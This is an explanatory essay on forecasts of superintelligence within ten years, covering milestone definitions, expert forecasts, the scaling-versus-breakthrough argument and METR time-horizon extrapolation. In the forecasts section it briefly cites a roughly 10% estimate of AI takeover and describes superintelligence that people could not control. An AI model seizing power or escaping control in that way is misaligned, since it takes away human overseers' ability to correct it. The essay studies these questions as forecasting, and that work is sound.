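# Is superintelligence within ten years a credible forecast? Trend extrapolation, unknown breakthroughs and the fusion comparison

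## What a ten-year forecast of superintelligence claims

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to negotiating contracts. Nobody has built such a system. The most capable AI today comes from large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to answer, reason and act. Many researchers and company leaders expect superintelligence within ten years, and in the autumn of 2026 some of them began to speak of one to four years. Critics reply that any such forecast has to assume either that scaling today's models will produce superintelligence or that someone will make a breakthrough nobody can yet describe. They add that backers of fusion power also promised it within decades, and it did not arrive.

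OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published on 22 May 2023, is an early public version of the ten-year claim. It calls it "conceivable" that, within a decade, AI will be better than experts in "most domains" and do as much productive work as a giant company. Calling this conceivable is a much weaker claim than calling it likely. Exceeding experts in "most domains" is also a lower bar than the statement's own definition of superintelligence, which is AI dramatically more capable than even AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI). The press dropped the caution at once. CBS News' *AI could be smarter than "experts" in 10 years, OpenAI CEO says* called the passage "Altman's prediction". OpenAI's ten years end on 22 May 2033, while a forecast of "within ten years" made in December 2026 runs until December 2036.

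### Which milestone?

AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but forecasters set quite different thresholds for it. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," as quoted in the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The paper *A Definition of AGI* defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg distinguishes two levels, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI can do everything human minds have managed, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies.

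The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, defines two more milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists once a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the world's best human ones. The group expects SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This comes close to superintelligence but requires only that the AI be better than the experts, by any margin. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the bar higher still, describing artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of people.

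These distinctions can shift a forecast by years even when forecasters agree on what will happen. For example, an AI might beat every expert at mathematics and coding but be unable to run a company. Current systems aren't far from this. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but at the start of 2026 Planned Obsolescence noted that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, still couldn't manage a profitable vending machine. Hypothetically, such an AI might arrive in 2028, while the skills of a chief executive (hiring, judging partners, holding to a plan while the market moves) might take until 2035. The table adds one more definition of AGI, from LEAP, an expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, which requires AI to surpass top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

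| Milestone | Year reached in the example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | 2028, probably | AI research is largely mathematics, code and experiments, though the system also needs judgement about which experiments to run |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | 2028 or somewhat later | Most people never run a company, but they do the everyday planning that running one draws on |
| AGI (OpenAI) | Between 2028 and 2035 | The answer turns on how much paid work resembles coding and how much resembles management |
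| AGI (LEAP) | Between 2028 and 2035 | Running a company might fall among the 10% of tasks at which the system may fail |
| TED-AI | 2035 | Virtually all tasks include management |
| Superintelligence | 2035 at the earliest | The system must also win by a wide margin |

Forecasts are even harder to compare when one of them leaves out the definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether anyone will be able to grade such forecasts, compares LEAP with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The review's last prediction is "AGI 2027", with no definition. LEAP's median is 2050. It is impossible to work out how much of the 23-year gap comes from different definitions and how much from different forecasters, because only LEAP gives a definition.

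A written definition does not end the argument either. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Brockman declared that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that AGI had arrived. Legg disagreed and thought Astra did not meet even OpenAI's own definition, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting.

### How developers make a language model

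Much of the dispute about when superintelligence will arrive is about how far current methods can go. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) identifies four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power used while the model answers, and the software that turns a model into an agent.

Developers first pretrain a neural network, which is in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers, on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the network assigns probabilities to the next word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make what actually came next more probable, and repeats this over trillions of words. Nobody programs in the rules of grammar or chemistry, but the network has to learn a good deal of chemistry to predict text about it well.

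A pretrained network is good at continuing text but rather poor at doing what someone asks. Reinforcement learning changes that by having the model attempt tasks, grading each attempt, and making the choices that led to high scores more probable. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do the grading by checking the proof or running the program's tests. For other work, somebody has to build a training environment. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of cross-border leveraged buyouts, for which a data company hires a specialist to design a simulated workplace with a data room, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of such environments. The imaginary system above is a mathematician and a coder before it is a chief executive in large part because computers can grade proofs and programs, while nobody has a quick,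 easy test of whether a company was well run.

A finished model can reason for longer by writing out intermediate steps before answering, trying an approach, checking it and backing up if necessary. More steps use more computing power but often produce better answers. Agent tools are ordinary software that lets the model run code, search, edit files, look at the results and act again, for hours if necessary and with many copies working at once.

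Scaling means developing models with more computing power, more data and more training of known kinds. A breakthrough, which some writers call a new paradigm, is a new design idea that makes possible what scaling cannot.

### How to read a date

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. Any single date is a summary of that spread, and different accurate summaries can leave readers with different impressions. For example, a forecaster might give superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, then 20% spread evenly over 2031 to 2036, and 40% for everything after that, including never. The most likely single year is 2028. The median, the point by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, is the end of 2033, because the first four years add up to 40% and the next three add another 10%. The probability of arrival by the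 end of 2036 is 60%.

The median is later than the most likely year because the forecast has a long tail. If the fast route fails, the obstacle might take decades to clear. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential or faster, uncertainty widens so quickly that a median may be of little use to a decision-maker. The phrase "by 2028" is also ambiguous, since it can mean before the year starts or before it ends. For people who expect superintelligence in a year or two, that difference is most of the forecast period.

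Many of the most striking probabilities are also conditional on nobody slowing development. To get an unconditional probability, a forecaster multiplies the conditional one by the chance that nobody slows down, then adds the chance of a slowdown times the chance of superintelligence despite it. If the conditional probability is one in three, the chance of no slowdown is 60%, and the chance of superintelligence despite a slowdown is 5%, the unconditional probability is 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.05, or about 22%. People who publish conditional forecasts often hope to bring about a slowdown. If they succeed and superintelligence doesn't appear, the forecast hasn't failed, but it is very hard to grade.

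Then there is the word "credible", which people use for claims of quite different strength.

A forecast is credible in the weakest sense if the evidence does not exclude it. The philosopher Dan Williams doubts that superintelligence is near but accepts that the forecast is credible in this sense. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he concedes that he knows of no decisive sceptical argument. OpenAI's use of "conceivable" is also a claim of this weakest kind.

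A stronger claim is that the forecast is probable enough to plan for. How probable it must be depends on the stakes, which is why people insure their houses against fires they don't expect to have. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes this position on the near term. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, but still considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that. He also considers a plan bad if it collapses when the crucial events come later.

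The strongest sense is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%. People can easily switch between senses in an argument. A critic might show that superintelligence by 2036 has less than a 50% chance and conclude that nobody needs to prepare for it, while an enthusiast might show that nothing rules it out and then treat it as certain.

### Who expects what in late 2026

The two best-known forecasts from Google DeepMind concern AGI. Legg long gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and repeated the figure in September 2026. Legg had earlier told an interviewer that full AGI would follow minimal AGI by three to six years, which means 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, say only that continued acceleration beyond full AGI "cannot be ruled out", which makes it credible only in the weakest sense.

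Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI sooner. In October he told the Wall Street Journal to expect it in two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year, according to 澎湃新闻's *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. That points to late 2028 or 2029. By AGI, Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), a Ukrainian account, adds that it would differ from today's models in thinking consistently and proposing original ideas. One proposed test, which Kanchwala calls the Einstein Test in *'It's Soon'*, is whether an AI that knew only the physics of 1911 could derive general relativity. His definition looks much like Legg's full AGI, so two founders of the same laboratory put roughly the same milestone at least two years apart. Some of the gap may be because Legg gave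 his interval earlier.

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Patel calls this superintelligence, though "at least as good as" describes something nearer TED-AI. The forecast rests on the expectation that AI will soon take over AI research and that the pace of progress will then jump, not on a high opinion of present models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, because such models lack basic abilities to learn.

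Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made the boldest of the four forecasts, speaking as a private citizen. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development does not slow. Superintelligence here means AI "much better than humans at almost everything", which people would have little chance of competing with or controlling. The figure in the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is for an AI takeover, not for the arrival of superintelligence. Because the chance of arrival by a given date cannot fall as the date moves out, Christiano's forecast implies a chance of at least about one in three within ten years, again if development does not slow.

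These forecasts are not independent. Patel, Christiano and the AI Futures Project all revised their dates in the same fortnight because of an early November report from METR, an independent evaluator, which found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Their revisions are therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached them separately. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), written before that report by a self-described moderate, argues that the competitive culture around the San Francisco laboratories amplifies any worry about AI.

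Williams lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, Séb Krier and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among the sceptics who take recent progress seriously. Williams thinks their strongest arguments are that AI will improve itself more slowly, and that superintelligence will be patchier and less powerful, than enthusiasts expect. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues the sceptical case on self-improvement.

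The AI researcher Ege Erdil is one of the few sceptics who attach numbers to their doubts. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance that AI progress will explode before 2029 and yield systems more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, four years outside the ten-year window, which implies no more than even odds of full automation within ten years. The ten-year forecast is still probable enough to plan for, as Erdil says. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who argued the other side, puts the chance of the same explosion before 2029 above 50%. The two agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge and that either one called for a plan.

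## The dilemma: scale today's models or wait for a breakthrough

The critics' argument against a ten-year forecast runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence within ten years requires either that LLM methods scale to it or that a new breakthrough arrives in time.
2. The evidence does not show that LLM methods scale that far.
3. Nobody can date a breakthrough that nobody can describe.
4. So the forecast is not credible.

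Yarrow Bouchard makes a particularly forceful version of this argument in two posts on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025), Bouchard sees "essentially no chance" of AGI within seven years. Bouchard expects some other kind of AI to overtake LLMs eventually, but says nobody knows what it is or how long it will take to find. Even if researchers found it early, Bouchard thinks, developing it into a working AGI would almost certainly take more than seven years. The second post, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), argues against the idea that LLMs could reach AGI without such a discovery. There Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well below 1 in 1,000, and in a later footnote the chance by the end of 2034 at well below 1 in 5,000. Both posts are about AGI, but anyone who thinks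 AGI this unlikely will presumably think the same of superintelligence.

Bouchard's most concrete argument against scaling is about electricity. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated what it would take to scale up LLMs' reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have. By Bouchard's account, they would need five times the electricity the world now generates in a year, plus a million data centres, for a modest gain in performance. This estimate assumes that the method doesn't change. Another argument is that models lack training data for some kinds of work. For example, there are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions or closed-door negotiations. Bouchard also thinks that systems that need thousands of times more practice than people can't keep up with jobs that keep changing.

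One of Bouchard's arguments has since failed. In November 2025 Bouchard asked why LLMs had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field. Genewein and colleagues now list several such ideas, including a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups.

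Many experts share the doubts about scaling. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling would lead to AGI. It also cites Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who has said the age of scaling is over. But a commenter on the post pointed out that most of these experts could consider AGI through scaling unlikely and still give it at least a 10% chance.

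Genewein and colleagues make a theoretical argument on the other side, based on AIXI, a mathematically defined ideal agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights with each observation, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Training a huge network to predict text is a rough but practical approximation of AIXI's prediction, and agent tools and reinforcement learning might supply the planning. If so, there may be no theoretical barrier between current methods and superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and note that today's models still have trouble with continual learning and robust planning.

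So premise 2 is true as worded, because the evidence doesn't show whether LLM methods scale to superintelligence. Even people who think superintelligence is coming often leave the question open. For example, the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning about superintelligence, has a page titled *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* The answer begins "It isn't clear" and adds that other approaches may get there soon even if LLMs don't.

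### Were the reasoning models of 2024 scaling or a breakthrough?

Premise 1 allows only two options, so past advances should fit one or the other. Reasoning models are hard to classify. They began in September 2024 with o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

There is a good case for calling reasoning models a breakthrough. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that o1 took less than 20% more computing power to train than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, yet it did far better on common science and mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI fitted a curve linking the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to the computing power used to pretrain them, then used it to estimate how much more GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about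 nine times as much. Across other benchmarks and a similar pair of Anthropic models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central figure of about 10. On these benchmarks, that is plausibly a bigger improvement than the one from the transformer, the 2017 network design on which LLMs are based.

One can also easily call o1 scaling. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and o1 was still an LLM. In its announcement, quoted in *what is o1; why is it a big deal?* (2024), OpenAI stressed that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time spent thinking. From the Anthropic models, Epoch AI estimates that about half of the gain comes from longer thinking, which is simply more computing power at a different stage. A factor of ten is also not extraordinary in this field. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power for the largest training runs grows about fourfold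 a year, which gives developers a factor of ten every twenty months anyway.

All of these estimates are rough. Epoch AI had few models to work with, left out other improvements from the same period, and relied on questions with checkable answers, where reasoning training helps most. About a tenth of the benchmarks it looked at showed essentially no improvement.

OpenAI's o1 is probably best described as an invention that gave developers something new to scale. OpenAI noted that the limits on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from the limits on pretraining. This mattered because pretraining seemed to be yielding less. In *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Raschka (2025) takes the muted reception of GPT-4.5 and Llama 4, both new models without reasoning training, as a sign that scaling model size and data alone was approaching its limits.

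Calling reasoning models either scaling or a breakthrough doesn't help the critics much. If they count as scaling, then scaling includes inventions of this size, and a critic who expects it to stall must also argue that such inventions will stop. If they count as a breakthrough, then breakthroughs can come from existing techniques. A critic at the start of 2024 could have said that pretraining would soon give diminishing returns and that nobody could date whatever came next. That critic would have been largely right on both counts, yet o1 came out that September. Superintelligence may, however, need a much bigger advance than o1.

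### Many small inventions, or AI as the inventor

Premise 1 also leaves out better algorithms, which have produced much of the progress so far. Genewein and colleagues estimate that they cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three a year. Most of this comes from many small improvements, not from a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Better chips multiply effective computing power by 1.5 a year, and higher spending multiplies it by 2.5. Over five years at these rates, chips and spending would multiply it by about 740, and algorithms would multiply it by another 243.

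A forecaster who extends this trend assumes that people will keep inventing things at roughly the usual rate. The forecast assumes more than bigger copies of today's models, but it doesn't depend on one great idea.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current approach from paradigm shifts. Evolutions include longer working memory, models that keep learning after release, and training for decisions in interactive settings, all of which have large research communities behind them. Paradigm shifts are larger changes, such as a new architecture or a new way of optimizing a network. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the standard recipe, which produces a model with frozen parameters, is not enough even for AGI. That is very close to premise 2, but they don't draw the critics' conclusion, because developers may be able to add the missing parts to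 today's models without replacing them.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, doubts this route too. He expects superintelligence to come from a learning algorithm much more like the brain's. In a July 2026 note to Byrnes (2025), *Foom & Doom 1*, he calls the popular story of a long tail of algorithmic improvements in LLMs "somewhat misleading". Improvements that let a model match earlier performance with less compute also don't necessarily give it an ability that no model has had before.

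LLMs might also find the new design themselves. LLM methods would then only have to scale until models can do good AI research, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) argues that models which never became superintelligent could still do conceptual research 100 times faster than people, and that this might speed up AI research enough to produce their successors. To rule this out, a critic needs a further premise, for example that LLMs learn too inefficiently to do research at all.

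Bouchard argues that research is one of the most changeable occupations, so a system that can't adapt from a little data can't do research the way people do. Byrnes expects LLMs to help find the new design, but only in the way Google and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, have already helped researchers.

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways to superintelligence, which can run in parallel and speed one another up. All four begin once AGI has been built and end with a system more capable than large organizations of people.

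| Pathway | How it would work | Main uncertainty | Place in the dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, more data and larger models | How much ability each increase in scale will buy | Scaling |
| Paradigm shift | Someone finds a new architecture or training method | What it will be and when it will come | Breakthrough |
| Groups of agents | Many AGI systems divide up the work, as people in a company do | How abilities emerge in large groups, which researchers understand poorly | Neither, unless running more copies counts as scaling |
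| Recursive self-improvement | AI improves AI, and the improved AI does more of the same | Whether progress explodes or fizzles out, with no precedent to go by | Scaling at first, perhaps a breakthrough later |

Some of the comparison supports the critics. Scaling is the only pathway for which past data allow even a rough forecast, and self-improvement might stall if nobody can build good enough tests of superhuman work. But once AGI exists, scaling alone might produce superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of AGI systems, each running far faster than today, would qualify, even if each one were only as capable as a person.

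### Why "cannot be dated" does not mean "far off"

Even if premises 1 to 3 are all true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because someone who has no idea when a breakthrough will come has no grounds for ruling out the next few years.

Suppose a forecaster gives LLM methods a 10% chance of reaching superintelligence within ten years. The forecaster also thinks that, if those methods fail, a breakthrough is equally likely to deliver it in any of the next fifty years, which means a 20% chance within ten. The total is 10% + 90% × 20%, or 28%. Neither route is likely to work in time, and success by either one is still unlikely overall, but a 28% chance is high enough to plan for.

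Byrnes accepts most of the critics' premises but rejects their conclusion. He thinks LLMs will not scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", but he guesses that AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away, which from 2025 means 2030 to 2050. He argues that the human brain proves a much better learning algorithm exists, and that people are already looking for it.

Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, asks how different the new design would have to be. He lists six landmarks on the road to modern LLMs, from neural networks in the 1950s to the reasoning methods of 2024, and treats them as a family tree. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun usually think the field went wrong at the transformer, which would leave neural networks and deep learning in place. Alexander also argues that past breakthroughs let scaling continue once an older method no longer turned scale into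 results efficiently. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out ideas they already have. That may be too optimistic, since nobody knows whether the right idea is among them.

Not knowing when a breakthrough will come is as much a problem for people who are sure that AGI is not coming soon. If the yearly chance of AGI were constant, a 1 in 5,000 chance over nine years would mean about 1 in 45,000 each year. Someone who has no idea when the breakthrough will come has no basis for a number that low.

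Bouchard reaches this conclusion partly by claiming that a new idea would need more than seven years to become a working AGI. This is a claim about how fast engineers work, and when a reader asked for reasons, Bouchard described it as an intuition from watching progress in AI. Others have the opposite intuition. Alexander notes that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of those years scaling up, which they wouldn't have to do again. Byrnes thinks a new approach could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most.

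Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, is more consistently uncertain. He wouldn't be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years, or if they had improved only in ordinary ways after five years.

### Who has to prove what?

Bouchard has a good reply to the argument from ignorance. Bouchard has no quarrel with people who say they have no idea when AGI will come, and says the post would not exist if everyone said that, but objects to people who name a date. Anyone who assumes that one unsolved problem will be solved can assume the same about all the others and pick whatever year sounds interesting. A forecaster who says 2029 should therefore be able to explain why the date isn't 2079.

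Bouchard also objects more pointedly that many forecasters moved their dates forward because LLMs improved. If they now expect superintelligence to come from a sudden invention instead, the progress of LLMs gave them no reason to move. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* makes the same objection, adding that neuroscientists have worked for a long time without finding the brain's core algorithm. Another commenter answers that cheap computing power is a separate reason to expect a breakthrough soon, because researchers can now afford many experiments on the scale of a human lifetime's thinking. In this commenter's view, cheap computing power and growing investment in AI research would not justify going above about 25% within ten years, but LLMs strengthen the case because a new approach could build on them.

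The reply is strongest against forecasters who don't say which route they are relying on. Byrnes thinks this is common. He says many researchers who focus on LLMs readily agree that AI methods might change in important ways before superintelligence, but answer every other question about the future as if methods will stay the same. Forecasters can avoid this problem by saying how much of their probability depends on LLM methods and how much on something new.

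But a forecast of "less than 1 in 5,000" needs reasons just as much as a forecast of "2029" does. Governments and companies also can't wait for somebody to prove a date, since doing nothing in the meantime is a bet that superintelligence is far off.

Premises 2 and 3 leave several empirical questions open. One is whether each further tenfold increase in computing power still adds as much ability as the last. Another is whether reasoning training carries over from mathematics and code to work that no computer can grade. In 2025 Epoch AI expected the benefits to spread, but to stay larger where answers are easy to check. For breakthroughs, the questions are how often inventions as important as the transformer have appeared, how long developers took to turn them into full-scale systems, and how much of that work AI can now do.

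## Forecasting by extending a trend

Many forecasters try to predict how far current methods will go by measuring progress so far. They choose a measure of AI ability, plot models' scores against their release dates and fit a curve. Then they decide what score would count as superintelligence and extend the curve to find the date when it reaches that score. They don't need to know which inventions will keep the curve rising.

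In 2019 nobody could have described the reasoning models of 2024, yet on METR's time-horizon chart, the best-known chart of AI progress, those models look like a somewhat steeper stretch of the same line. The chart shows the length of task that a model can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

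### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed comparing AI systems with people by the length of the tasks they can do. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience, to attempt a set of tasks as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, then gives each AI agent six attempts at every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.

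If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success and *b* determines how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly 50%.

Success rates fall surprisingly slowly as tasks get longer. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, at about 14 hours and its 80% horizon at about one hour. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% therefore means choosing tasks about 14 times shorter. These two figures imply that *b* is about 0.53, and on the same curve the 99% horizon would be roughly eight seconds. The eight-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, since METR would need many more very short tasks to measure 99% reliability. But a model with a 14-hour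 horizon clearly can't be left alone with 14-hour tasks, because it would fail about half of them.

An AI's time horizon is the amount of human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate, according to METR's (2026) note on the limits of its method. People often mistake it for the time an AI can work on its own, but the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. The AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so the 50% doesn't apply to each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

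The task also has to be hard to split up. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### Fitting the curve

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. An exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date.

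The doubling time depends on the start date the forecaster chooses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the whole period from 2019, 131 days (95% confidence interval 107 to 161) for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. A doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while one of 89 days multiplies it by 17.

The measured doubling time also depends on the tasks. METR had just enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and on the old set the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Progress looked about a fifth faster on the larger set, although the models were mostly the same.

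METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), uses much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main figures from The Information: the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold a year.

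These numbers are uncertain. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a wider interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model could already do nearly everything in the test, so there was little left to distinguish a good model from a better one. Many of the human times for long tasks are also guesses. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Faisal reports that most of the times in the November set are estimates too.

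METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimates of individual horizons. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If METR has overestimated every human time by the same factor, every model's horizon is too high by that factor and the slope stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. For example, METR might have given the hardest tasks to its best people, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data.

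Doublings of the time horizon may also not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between two minutes and 30 minutes, tasks hardly got harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

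This casts some doubt on the fast growth since 2023, because GPT-4 started that period with a horizon of about three and a half minutes and later models had an easy stretch ahead of them. But the easy stretch can't explain the growth since February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with a horizon of about 60 minutes, already above that stretch. Opus 4.5 followed nine months later with 320 minutes on METR's enlarged test, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

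### From a horizon to a date

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to the starting point. A reasonable starting point is 16 hours in spring 2026. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that May, it warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its tasks. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, which takes seven doublings. A 40-year career is 80,000 hours, which takes 12.3.

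| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | Date if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (170 hours) | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | End of 2029 | Mid-2033 |

All of these dates fall within ten years. Even the career-length task would slip past December 2036 only if the doubling time averaged more than ten months from now on, which is slower than METR has measured over any of these periods. Errors in the starting point change the dates little. If the true horizon in the spring of 2026 was 2.3 times shorter than METR's estimate, each forecast requires 1.2 more doublings, which take about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. Requiring 80% reliability adds a longer delay. If the gap stays as it was for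 Opus 4.6, that requirement adds 3.8 doublings, or 14 months at the fast rate and a little over two years at the slow one.

The weak step is the choice of target, because a model that could do a career's worth of programming in one go would be extraordinary but might not be superintelligent. METR compares AI with skilled contractors who are new to the project, not with the best people in the world. Time is also a poor measure of the hardest work. Most physicists could not have found general relativity in 40 years or in 400, so it's hard to say how long that task was. A superintelligence should be able to do tasks that no person could do in any length of time, for which the time horizon is undefined or perhaps infinite.

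Some forecasters take seriously the idea that the horizon could become infinite. Todd reports that many people expect it to start growing faster than exponentially. They reason that an AI that can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for a project of several weeks should also be able to handle one of several months. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 36 months.

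A commenter on Todd's post used to find the argument for a speed-up convincing and no longer does. A junior developer doesn't become ready to guide a million-line program over several years just by getting good at projects that last several weeks. The data through early 2025 also favoured a plain exponential. A forecaster who assumes a speed-up is therefore adding a theory to the trend, and much of the forecast then depends on that theory.

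### An index with no finish line

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, merges many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which avoids relying on a single set of tasks. Todd counted 37 benchmarks in the spring of 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

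Ten more years at that rate would add 140 points and bring the index to 314. The scale doesn't show what a model with that score could do, because it has no natural zero and no score that marks human level. Todd mentions that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, serves as a reference point at 130. A forecaster can therefore say that 314 is more than four times as far above that model as Fable 5.2 is now, but not whether 314, or 200, is superintelligence.

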